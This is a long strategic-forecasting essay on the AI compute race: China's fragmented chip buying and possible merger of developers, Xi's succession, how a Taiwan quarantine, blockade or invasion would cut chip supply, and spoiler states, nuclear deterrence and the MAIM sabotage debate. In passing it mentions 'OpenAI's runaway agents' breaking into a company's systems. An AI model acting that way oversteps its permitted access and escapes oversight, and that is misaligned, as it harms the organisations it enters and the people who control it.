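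Officials want to link such sites into a national computing grid, though *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as a project lasting decades. The industry ministry is still building a system to monitor the country's computing power. If Washington and Beijing ever exchange lists of their data centres, China could therefore unintentionally submit an inaccurate one.

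### Companies that want Nvidia's chips

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, at about $27,000 each, when customs officers blocked the chips in January (TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026)). Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. It also reportedly feared that the chips had hidden weaknesses, because they had to pass through the United States so that Washington could take its 25% cut, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

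Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that officials partly relented in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the NDRC approves purchases one at a time. The price of an eight-chip server has tripled on the unofficial market. The "paucity of orders" that Bessent described is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese companies want.

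They may not be able to get enough domestic chips either. James cites unconfirmed leaked remarks that DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000. After Washington restricted remote access to chips abroad in November, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, but they favour different chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*). Tencent may spend more on Enflame, which it backs, while Alibaba and ByteDance are spending more on chips they design themselves. Software written for one kind of chip usually needs rewriting for another, so American restrictions could make China's compute less dependent on Nvidia but harder to pool.

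The state also restricts who can buy these companies and where their staff can travel. In 2026 it blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Press reports in early 2025 said officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States. Such limits keep skills in the country, but they give ambitious founders a reason to start their next company elsewhere.

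### Experts who disagree about extreme risks

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings by Chinese experts, including one that AI could eventually replace humans and cause their extinction. MIRI wants governments to stop work on superintelligence, so it had good reason to look for the most worried experts. A much more sceptical essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls AI risk assessment "strategic gamesmanship" and argues that American talk of existential danger makes Silicon Valley's companies seem indispensable.

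Official policy contains some of both views. A risk framework published in 2025 by two bodies under the CAC covers loss of human control, but the Carnegie Endowment finds that safety still comes second to growth. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, logogram points out that public statements in China are an uncertain guide to private opinion. A serious accident would probably help the worried experts, while those who want to go faster would benefit if China fell further behind the United States.

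### Competition without a national project

If nothing forces a change, the provinces will keep building data centers and each company will train on its own mix of chips. Suppose that by 2028 China has the equivalent of 3 million H100s. Companies use 70% of it to run models for customers, and five developers share the rest equally. Each developer then has the equivalent of 180,000 H100s for research and training, whereas a single project would have 900,000.

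China might still do well this way. Competing developers have produced open-weight models close to the frontier, and one company's failed idea doesn't hold back the other four. But China would have no national champion like DeepCent in *AI 2027*, so American officials who planned for one would overestimate how quickly China could respond to a breakthrough.

### Centralisation after a shock

A sudden setback, such as an AI disaster or a chip cut-off that left Chinese models a year further behind, could persuade the leadership to merge the developers. It would probably put one senior official in charge, send the best chips to a few sites and order companies to release engineers. Some of the groundwork exists. Xi has tied AI to the "new national system", in which the Party directs ministries and companies towards a shared goal (Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization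 Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*). DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

Merging takes time, during which little research gets done. Let *k* be the merged project's usable compute as a multiple of one developer's, and *w* the months lost to the merger. The project overtakes what a single developer would have done after *t* months, where:

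*k*(*t* − *w*) = *t*, so *t* = *kw* / (*k* − 1)

If the merged project has five times the compute but loses six months to the merger, it catches up after seven and a half months. If incompatible chips reduce the advantage to twice the compute, catching up takes a year, or two years if the merger also takes twice as long. Centralising therefore makes sense for a long contest but could easily come too late if AI had already begun to automate AI research. The merged project's 900,000 H100 equivalents would be less than a fifth of what Google alone has now.

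The November restrictions were a moderate shock. Z.ai's next flagship model is behind schedule, and Moonshot has warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. So far the companies have responded by changing suppliers, and there is no public sign of a merger.

### The 2027 congress and the succession

The Communist Party will hold its five-yearly congress in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. Most analysts expect him to take a fourth term. He has no recognised successor, and Deng Yuwen, a Chinese writer and scholar, thinks one is unlikely to emerge before the congress (Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*). Naming an heir would give a subordinate power that Xi might not be able to control, but the longer he waits, the greater the risk of a succession struggle if he dies or falls ill. In American life tables, a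 man of 73 has roughly a 12–15% chance of dying within four years, though the risk should be lower for a leader with excellent medical care.

Before the congress, officials hoping for promotion have reason to announce impressive projects and avoid decisions that rivals could attack, such as importing American chips. A contested succession could do more damage. Ding Xuexiang, whom some observers mention as a possible successor, chairs the Party's science and technology commission. In May he toured data centres and called for self-reliance in computing, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). If he lost a power struggle, officials might hesitate to carry out plans associated with him. A new leader who needed the support of companies and richer provinces might let them buy more foreign chips, but one who depended on the security services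 might let them buy fewer.

### How little outsiders can see

Almost everything about Xi's succession is guesswork. In August 2025, The Diplomat's *China's Political Calendar as a Guide to Leadership Succession* mentioned rumours of a rift between Xi and his top general, Zhang Youxia, and said outsiders couldn't confirm them. By October 2026 the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had shrunk from seven members to two, and Zhang was not one of them. The rumours may have been right, but many others about Xi's health and retirement were also circulating, and outsiders couldn't tell which to believe.

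Outsiders can see what Beijing announces and what companies buy, but they can only guess who argued for those decisions. Sheehan calls parts of his own account of the ministries informed speculation. Lieberthal faced the same problem in a more open period, when no foreign scholar had regular access to anyone at the rank of minister or above.

### When Beijing overrides everyone

Critics of this branch can point out that the leadership gets its way when it cares enough. It stopped a $54 billion chip order in January, blocked Meta's purchase and subdued the big technology companies in a crackdown from 2020 to 2022. On this view, the disputes concern details, and Beijing would end them if it thought the AI race was at stake.

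The examples are good evidence that Beijing can forbid things. It can stop a shipment with one order to customs. Building a useful national computing network is harder because dozens of local governments and companies have to share information and give up projects they want. Beijing has been trying to build one since 2021, with mixed results. Researchers at the Asia Society Policy Institute warn that Xi's dominance does not make him omnipotent. Beijing could therefore probably cut off foreign access quickly if it chose to, but would probably need a year or more to build a national project.

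### Score sheet for Chinese division

This branch occurs if, by the end of 2030, either Beijing puts the frontier work of at least two leading developers under one state-appointed management, or Xi leaves office and his successors reverse a major AI policy within a year. Wasteful competition among provinces doesn't count, because it already exists.

Suppose a middle-power government spends $8 million over four years on analysts who read Chinese procurement notices, company filings and provincial budgets. If the branch has a 5% chance of occurring, the work breaks even only if it saves $160 million in that case. Savings of that size are plausible for a country whose companies sell billions of dollars' worth of memory and machines to China, since a merger could cancel many of their orders. The warning times are rough judgements.

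| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |
| Decisions changed | Follow provinces and companies as well as Beijing; limit exporters' reliance on a few Chinese buyers | Track each Chinese developer separately; expect a merged one to stop publishing weights | Washington talks to several ministries and considers whether new controls would push China to centralise. Beijing sets common software standards for its chips |
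| Cost of the hedge | Low for analysts; moderate for exporters who turn down orders | Low | Low for talks; moderate for standards, which some Chinese chipmakers would resist |
| Signposts | Several developers' chips go to one site: six months to a year | The state takes large stakes in more developers: about a year | A younger civilian joins the military commission, as Xi did two years before taking power: about two years. Xi falls seriously ill: little or no warning |
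| Visible in public sources? | Partly, in procurement notices and satellite images | Mostly, in company records | The appointment, yes, because state media would announce it. The illness, probably not |

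## A Taiwan crisis traced through the chip supply

In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a story posted online in April 2025 as a reply to *AI 2027*, China invades Taiwan in late 2026 because it is short of chips. The invasion is quick, and TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep China from getting it. The United States and China each start building a replacement, which will take more than four years. The story covers the war in little more than a paragraph and uses it to slow AI down.

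The story leaves out most of what a planner would need to know. In it, Taiwan never runs short of electricity, no insurer cancels a policy, and the American economy is recovering within about a year of losing its main source of advanced chips. The story also includes no crisis short of invasion, though China has several ways to interrupt or redirect Taiwan's chip supply without landing troops.

### Four kinds of crisis

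In a customs quarantine, China's coast guard orders ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to report to mainland customs, and stops some of them. In a blockade, China's armed forces stop nearly all traffic. In an invasion, they try to occupy the island. In a political accommodation, Taiwan accepts Beijing's terms without a fight, perhaps because Washington has stopped backing it.

The table gives judgements of how each would probably affect the chip industry. A long quarantine could easily turn into a blockade.

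| | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Production continues, with some chemicals late | Production stops within weeks | Production stops almost at once | Production continues |
| Packaging | Stops if China turns back foreign memory | Stops | Stops, and fighting may wreck the plants | Continues, perhaps for different customers |
| Staff | Stay | Foreign engineers leave if they can | Many flee, fight or refuse to work | Some emigrate |
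| Insurance | Costs more | Most insurers withdraw | Ends automatically if the United States fights China | Little change |
| Energy imports | Mostly arrive | Gas runs out in about ten days | Stop | Little change |

A quarantine could stop AI chips while food and fuel still get through. Finished chips leave Taiwan by air, and the high-bandwidth memory inside them comes mostly from South Korea. If China turned back the cargo planes carrying that memory, TSMC could still make the processors but couldn't finish the chips. China would call this law enforcement, so Taiwan's partners might argue for weeks about whether it justified a military response.

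Taiwan's electricity fails first in a blockade. The island imports more than 95% of its energy, generates over 40% of its electricity from gas, and stores only enough gas for about a week and a half. Even a brief power cut at a chip factory can ruin wafers that are partway through production. A chip takes four to six months to make, so if a three-month blockade ruined the wafers in progress, customers could lose about eight months of deliveries.

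A loss of insurance could stop shipping to Taiwan before a naval blockade did. Insurers can usually cancel a ship's war cover at a few days' notice. Standard policies also end automatically if war breaks out between any two of Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Governments could insure ships themselves, but they would still have to find crews willing to sail.

An accommodation would leave the factories undamaged and change who gets the chips. On 12 November 2026 Xi Jinping said that unification must happen and that he wanted it to be peaceful. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a partial version, in which China blockades Taiwan or takes some outlying islands, and Washington ends the crisis by loosening export controls or giving China access to TSMC's technology. American officials who didn't expect much from AI might consider that a small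 concession.

### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

The research firm IDC forecast that TSMC would have about 73% of the world's contract chipmaking in 2026 (Taipei Times, 2025). That figure includes chips for cars and washing machines. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*.

Taiwan's share of chip packaging matters as much for AI as its share of processors. TSMC packages the leading American AI chips using a process called CoWoS. It now makes some of their processors in Arizona, but Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that these must be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing. A blockade of Taiwan would leave those processors unfinished unless someone packaged them elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable to assume that losing Taiwan would remove about 90% of new AI chips outside China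 for the first year, and possibly more.

### What a supply cut does to compute

Existing chips keep running when the supply of new ones stops. If *S* is the stock of chips at the start, *g* the factor by which it would normally grow in a year, and *l* the share of new chips lost, the stock after a year is:

*S* × (1 + (*g* − 1)(1 − *l*))

Suppose the stock of chips would have tripled, but 90% of the new chips never arrive. The stock then reaches 1 + 2 × 0.1, or 1.2 times its starting level. It grows by 20% instead of 200%, but nobody has less compute than before.

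The effect of a Taiwan crisis on a rivalry depends on who makes chips at home. In this invented example, both blocs would normally triple their chip stock. Bloc A gets all its chips from Taiwan, and bloc B gets only half. Taiwanese deliveries to both fall by 90%.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2 | 5 times |
| After a normal year | 30 | 6 | 5 times |
| After a year without most Taiwanese chips | 12 | 4.2 | 2.9 times |

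B loses chips too, but it gains on A because its own factories keep working.

Current estimates, however, show that US AI computing power has been growing much faster than China's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that sellers had supplied the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI has since found that each quarter's additions are about 2.5 times those of a year before. At that rate, the world would have about 53 million by the end of 2026 and 137 million by the end of 2027, with the United States holding 72%.

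China's 10% share would be about 5 million, but 4 million is a safer guess for the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from selling data centre chips in China. Few H200s have got through since. The table assumes that China would add 1.5 million in 2027 and make a million of them itself. That fits a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

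| Millions of H100 equivalents | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 38 | 4 | about 10 times |
| End of 2027, no crisis | 98 | 5.5 | about 18 times |
| End of 2027, Taiwanese supply cut by 90% | 44 | 5 | about 9 times |
| End of 2027, accommodation that sends China a fifth of America's new chips | 86 | 17.5 | about 5 times |

On these figures, a war over Taiwan would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, but China still wouldn't catch up within a year. Losing the last 10% of new chips as well would only reduce the American lead to about 8 times. Chip failures might matter more, because if 5% of American chips broke down during the year, the country would lose 2 million, a third of the 6 million it added.

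An accommodation would narrow the gap much more than an invasion, even though it would destroy nothing, so a planner who considers only a war over Taiwan would miss the larger effect. The one-fifth share is hypothetical, but the American lead would still fall to about 8 times if China got only a tenth.

A supply cut lasting several years would favour China more. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. But if Nvidia had lost 90% of its production by then, the two companies would be roughly level. Huawei would still need to get that memory, which would be harder in a war.

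Frontier companies could also keep adding computing power for a while without newly made chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If those two quadrupled their use while the total stayed flat, they would take 60–80% of it. They would have to outbid other users or persuade the government to requisition chips for them, and hospitals and small companies would run short first. A Taiwan crisis might therefore delay the next frontier model by less than a year while badly disrupting ordinary uses of AI.

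### How long recovery would take

*Taiwan war timelines* cites published estimates of the recovery time that range from 20 months to 15 years. The shorter estimate is the time other companies would need to catch up with TSMC, which probably means matching its technology rather than its output. The longer estimate assumes that the world's production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s and stays there.

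TSMC's building schedule suggests something in between. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new factory takes two to three years. The company planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026 and expected that spending to yield hardly any extra chips before 2028. TSMC builds with its own engineers and friendly suppliers. A rival would have to build during a war, while every other chipmaker was trying to buy the same machines, and then learn how to get a high share of usable chips from them. Replacing most of the lost output therefore seems more likely to take four years or more than 20 months.

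Packaging might recover sooner. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, multiplying by roughly 2.2 each year. If companies outside Taiwan started with 5,000 a month and grew just as fast, they would match TSMC's 2025 level in a little over three years. The starting figure is invented, and these companies could grow more slowly because few have TSMC's experience.

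The main alternatives to Taiwan are TSMC's Arizona site, Samsung's factories in South Korea and Texas, and Intel's in the United States. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2025) cites a 2025 projection by the research firm TrendForce that the United States would have about 22% of the world's production of advanced processors by 2030, twice its share in 2021. Much of that capacity will make chips for phones and laptops. A government could order factories to make AI chips first, but Nvidia couldn't simply send its designs to Samsung or Intel, because getting a chip to work on a new company's process takes years, according to Stratechery. TSMC Arizona could use the existing designs, so a packaging plant next to it would probably do more than anything else to ease the first year of a crisis.

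### War games and economic losses

The American think tank CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times and published the results in January 2023. It set the invasion in 2026 and varied assumptions such as which countries joined the fighting and how well weapons worked. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won when no other country came to Taiwan's aid.

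For a study published in July 2025, the same team ran 26 games simulating a blockade, varying how much force each side was willing to use. If no fuel got through, Taiwan ran out of gas after about ten days, coal after seven weeks and oil after twenty. Without gas and coal, power stations could generate roughly a fifth of the normal amount. TSMC normally uses around 9% of Taiwan's electricity, so running its factories would take nearly half of what was left. A government would be unlikely to put chips ahead of hospitals and water pumps. The team also concluded that a blockade was not a low-risk option for China, because both sides came under pressure to escalate.

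War games are better at showing what can go wrong than how often it would. Because the designers chose which assumptions to vary, 20 wins in 24 runs doesn't mean the chance of winning is 83%.

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the first-year cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's output, and of a blockade at about half that. These estimates combined the effects of lost chips, interrupted trade and falling financial markets. A war would cost China about 17% of its output and the United States about 7%. Rhodium Group, a research firm, had estimated in December 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Its figure is lower mainly because it left out sanctions and knock-on effects. Both firms made their estimates before most of the AI boom. Spending on AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year,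 so the estimates probably understate what a chip shortage would cost today.

### How likely a crisis is

*Taiwan war timelines* quotes odds from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. It gives Xi's age as 72, so the odds date from before June 2026. They imply a risk of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029. At that rate, the chance of an invasion over the four years to the end of 2030 would be 34%.

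That is probably too high, and the writer also thought the 22% was a little high. In October American officials said that an invasion before 2028 was looking less and less likely, according to La Jornada's *Trump afirma que EE.UU. no apoya la independencia de Taiwán dice China*. Xi has removed most of the generals who would have to lead an invasion. But the writer believes the Manifold odds don't cover blockades, and other markets gave a more limited conflict a higher chance.

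American policy has given Beijing some reason to wait. Taiwan seems to have come up only briefly at the September summit, though China kept up its military drills and political pressure (Chew 2026, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*). According to Xinhua, China's official news agency, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. This is the long-standing American position (IBTimes UK, *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*). Beijing wants Washington to say that it *opposes* independence, which would be a real change.

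Xi urged Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan. The Chinese account didn't mention American arms sales (Hindustan Times' *Xi warns US of major setbacks in ties*), but those sales may be the better guide to American policy. Trump approved $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan in December 2025. A second package, worth $14 billion and including Patriot missiles, has stalled. In May he called it a good "bargaining chip", and officials in Taipei think it may slip into 2027 (CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*). The delay is weak evidence that Washington would abandon Taiwan, because Congress still strongly supports the island, but it suggests that planners should take an accommodation with Beijing more seriously than they would have a few years ago.

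### Whether chips protect Taiwan

According to the "silicon shield" argument, America is more likely to defend Taiwan because it needs the island's chips, and China is less likely to attack because it needs them too. Chen Ming-chi, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, made the first point in November when he told reporters that Taiwan is "structurally important" and "in the middle of the whole AI revolution".

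The second claim is getting weaker. Stratechery argues that if only the United States could use Taiwan's chips to build powerful AI, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles alone. It recommends keeping China dependent by selling it Nvidia's chips and letting Huawei buy from TSMC, while refusing to sell it chipmaking machines.

This remedy would shrink the American lead to about 5 times if China bought a fifth of the new chips that would otherwise go to America, the same as in an accommodation. Beijing has also turned down much of what Washington offered, leaving 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong, and China can't become dependent on chips it won't import. Stratechery is right that export controls reduce what China would lose by attacking, but China would still lose a great deal of ordinary trade, which would probably hurt it far more than losing AI chips.

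Whether TSMC's factories survive an invasion matters less than it seems for the first year or two, because even undamaged factories would probably produce few advanced chips under occupation. They depend on foreign machines, chemicals and engineers, and ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely. *Taiwan war timelines* adds that China would have trouble getting TSMC's employees to cooperate. Destruction matters more to the long recovery, because intact factories could restart years sooner if the sides made peace.

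The hardest question is whether fear of losing the AI race would make Beijing act sooner. It has a possible motive, since the table shows that a supply cut would leave the American lead at about 9 times instead of 18. But an attack can't remove the 38 million H100 equivalents that America already has. If American companies were months from superintelligence, cutting off new chips would probably come too late. Beijing would have to attack years earlier, when it would be least sure that AI was worth a war.

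Beijing's refusal to import more H200s doesn't suggest that kind of fear. *Taiwan war timelines* argues that a war has a decent chance of starting for other reasons before either government takes advanced AI seriously. Xi may want to secure his legacy, for instance, or believe that China's advantages will soon fade. AI would then shape the war's consequences without having caused it. If leaders on either side came to see AI as decisive once the fighting had begun, they might also attack data centres and chip factories elsewhere, which would bring nuclear risks.

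### Score sheet for a Taiwan crisis

This branch occurs if, by the end of 2030, Chinese pressure or force cuts deliveries of advanced chips from Taiwan by at least half for three months, or an accommodation gives Beijing a say over who can buy them.

Suppose a frontier company spends $500 million adapting its own AI chip so that Samsung or Intel could make it. If the crisis has a 10% chance of happening, the work must save $5 billion in that crisis to break even, which is the value of 125,000 chips at $40,000 each. Chips would cost far more in a severe shortage. The hedge is plausible if the company also reserves factory space. Otherwise it is nearly worthless, because every other customer would be asking for the same space. The warning times are rough judgements.

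| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Invasion: up to about a third, from old play-money odds, and probably lower. Other kinds: no forecast found | Same | Same |
| Decisions changed | Decide which services get scarce compute first; agree with allies on how to answer a quarantine; offer sites for packaging plants | Reserve packaging outside Taiwan; adapt one chip for a second manufacturer; plan a year of research with no new chips | Washington pays for packaging in Arizona and plans for an accommodation as well as a war. Beijing weighs the lost trade against a temporary gain in AI |
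| Cost of the hedge | Low for plans; high for packaging plants | High, and the second chip may be worse | High for factories. Taiwan may see them as a sign that America will need it less |
| Signposts | China orders ships bound for Taiwan to report to mainland customs: days to weeks before chip deliveries fall | Insurers add Taiwan's waters to their war-risk list: days. A large packaging plant opens in Arizona: the risk falls within a year | Trump says the United States opposes independence: months or years before an accommodation. China gathers ferries and calls up reservists: one to three months before an invasion |

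## Russia and other nuclear-armed states outside the race

Yandex's Chervonenkis, long the fastest Russian machine on the public supercomputer ranking, has about 1,600 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and would need about 80 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. But Russia has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads and a long record of sabotage abroad, which make it the most likely spoiler. A state this far behind can still shape the outcome if it can delay the leaders or frighten them into bargaining.

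### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is central to nuclear deterrence because attacking a state that has it would be suicidal. A state that lost it might have to accept almost any demand. According to 80,000 Hours, AI might take it away by finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons, disabling its command networks, or improving missile defence.

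Russia was worried about American missile defences and precise non-nuclear weapons that could kill a country's leaders before the AI race. According to Zonebourse's *Qu'est-ce que le partenariat stratégique "nouvelle ère" de Poutine et Xi ?*, Russia and China complained jointly about both in May 2024.

**Finding the weapons.** AI can search radar images and other sensor data for mobile launchers much faster than human analysts can. But if a missile takes half an hour to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can by then be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, so the attacker has to keep tracking it. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers without a confirmed kill. Sensors and decoys have both improved greatly since then.

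Submarines are even harder to track. The United States tracked many Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, but modern ones are quieter. Lawfare describes them as small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean, hundreds of feet down. AI can pick out a faint signal only if a sensor has received it.

An attacker must also find nearly everything. The table assumes that each launcher's fate is independent.

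| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

Small arsenals are therefore much more vulnerable than Russia's. But a sensor that finds one launcher may find them all, so the real chance of complete success could be higher than the table shows.

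**Intercepting the missiles.** The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, designed for a small attack by a country like North Korea. They couldn't stop a full attack by Russia, which has about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed. They would be more useful after a US first strike had destroyed most of Russia's launchers. If five launchers survived with four warheads each, and defences stopped 90% of the warheads, two would be expected to get through, with a 12% chance that none would. AI might help by distinguishing warheads from decoys. But Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this.

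OpenAI's runaway agents showed that AI can break into a well-run company's systems, but using AI to block a nuclear launch order would probably be harder. Missiles can run on 1950s technology, and some launch arrangements barely need a network. British submarines, for example, carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case London is destroyed. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery. However, a government might enter a crisis without knowing that someone had already compromised its systems.

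AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s. Such a strike is conceivable against a small arsenal, but a reliable strike on Russia by 2030 seems very unlikely because all three methods would have to work almost perfectly on the first attempt.

Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of such a strike could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis, and that weaker states might hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if its leaders died. It also had a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

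### The spoiler's decision

A spoiler acts early if its expected loss from waiting is greater than the cost of acting plus the expected cost of retaliation. That assumes acting removes the danger completely, which sabotage rarely does. Let *u* be the chance that the leader comes to dominate the spoiler, *V* what the spoiler would then lose, and *e* the share of this expected loss that acting would prevent. Acting costs *A*, and retaliation has a probability *r* and a cost *R*. The spoiler acts when:

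*e* × *u* × *V* > *A* + *rR*

In this invented example, domination would cost the spoiler $5 trillion.

| | Covert hacking | Missile attack on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss prevented | 3% | 40% |
| Cost of acting | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected retaliation | 10% of $100 billion = $10 billion | 30% of $2 trillion = $600 billion |
| Loss prevented if domination is 10% likely | $15 billion | $200 billion |
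| Loss prevented if domination is 40% likely | $60 billion | $800 billion |
| Acts if domination is more likely than | 7% | 31% |

This spoiler starts hacking long before it considers a missile attack. Even if the spoiler never fires its nuclear weapons, they make the leader less willing to retaliate. If they cut the chance of retaliation for a missile attack from 30% to 10%, the spoiler would attack once it thought domination was 11% likely.

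The leader can also make an attack less attractive. If it spread its work across more sites, so that an attack prevented only 20% of the loss, the 31% threshold would rise to 62%. Alternatively, it could make domination seem less likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to dominate its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. Such a promise would be unlikely to reassure a government that was certain of American domination, but it might keep a less certain government's estimate of that risk below the threshold for war.

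*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that controls built into AI hardware could help assure other states that a project won't undermine their nuclear deterrents. But Russia would have to trust chips its rivals designed. It would also be hard to determine from any chip whether a model was analyzing ocean noise to count whales or to track submarines.

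### From espionage to nuclear threats

A spoiler's options run roughly from mild to severe:

1. **Espionage.** It steals models or research. This doesn't slow the leader down, but it makes the spoiler less far behind.
2. **Deniable sabotage.** It damages undersea cables or power lines and blames an accident. Cutting a cable would disrupt cloud customers, but a training run inside one data centre would carry on.
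3. **Cyberattacks on AI projects.** It corrupts a training run or damages equipment. Developers can usually restart from a saved copy.
4. **Conventional attacks.** It strikes data centres or chip factories, which would be an act of war.
5. **Nuclear threats.** It says it will use nuclear weapons unless a project stops. The other side may not believe it, since carrying out the threat would probably destroy the spoiler too.

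The easiest targets for Russia may belong to countries other than the AI leader. A factory in the Netherlands or a cable in the Baltic is closer to Russia than a data centre in Virginia, so a middle power could be attacked over another country's AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states expect their rivals to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, so none of them makes such a bid. The sabotage would start small and escalate if the project continued.

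MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes before its rival's AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research would clearly justify disruption.

Critics doubt that states could agree on when to strike, or recognize that moment in time. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that AI progress has no red line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that AI speeds up research a little more with each model, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and foreign spies have less information.

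Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid despite uncertainty about how Washington would respond. They are right that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line, but a state still has to know roughly how far along its rival is, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain makes its fastest progress mostly out of public view.

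Another objection is that sabotage might only cause delays. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects without halting them. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If developers secured their projects against hacking, only missile threats would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

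Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it can push developers towards less risky methods and make a bid for dominance more expensive. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. The second point is a fair reply to the complaint that MAIM causes conflict, but it doesn't show that MAIM would prevent conflict.

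Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects resilient enough that attacking them wouldn't be worthwhile. His plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side ever faces sudden defeat. If he is wrong about that, leaders may well abandon their promises.

### Whether it holds with three players

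MIRI's analysis deliberately leaves out third parties. With Russia included, the threat of sabotage is no longer mutual, because Russia has no frontier project to disable. The United States would have to threaten something else, such as Russia's oil exports or its forces. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models.

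Attribution also becomes more important with three players. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since a developer will fear sabotage either way. But Washington could easily blame Beijing for a Russian attack and retaliate against China.

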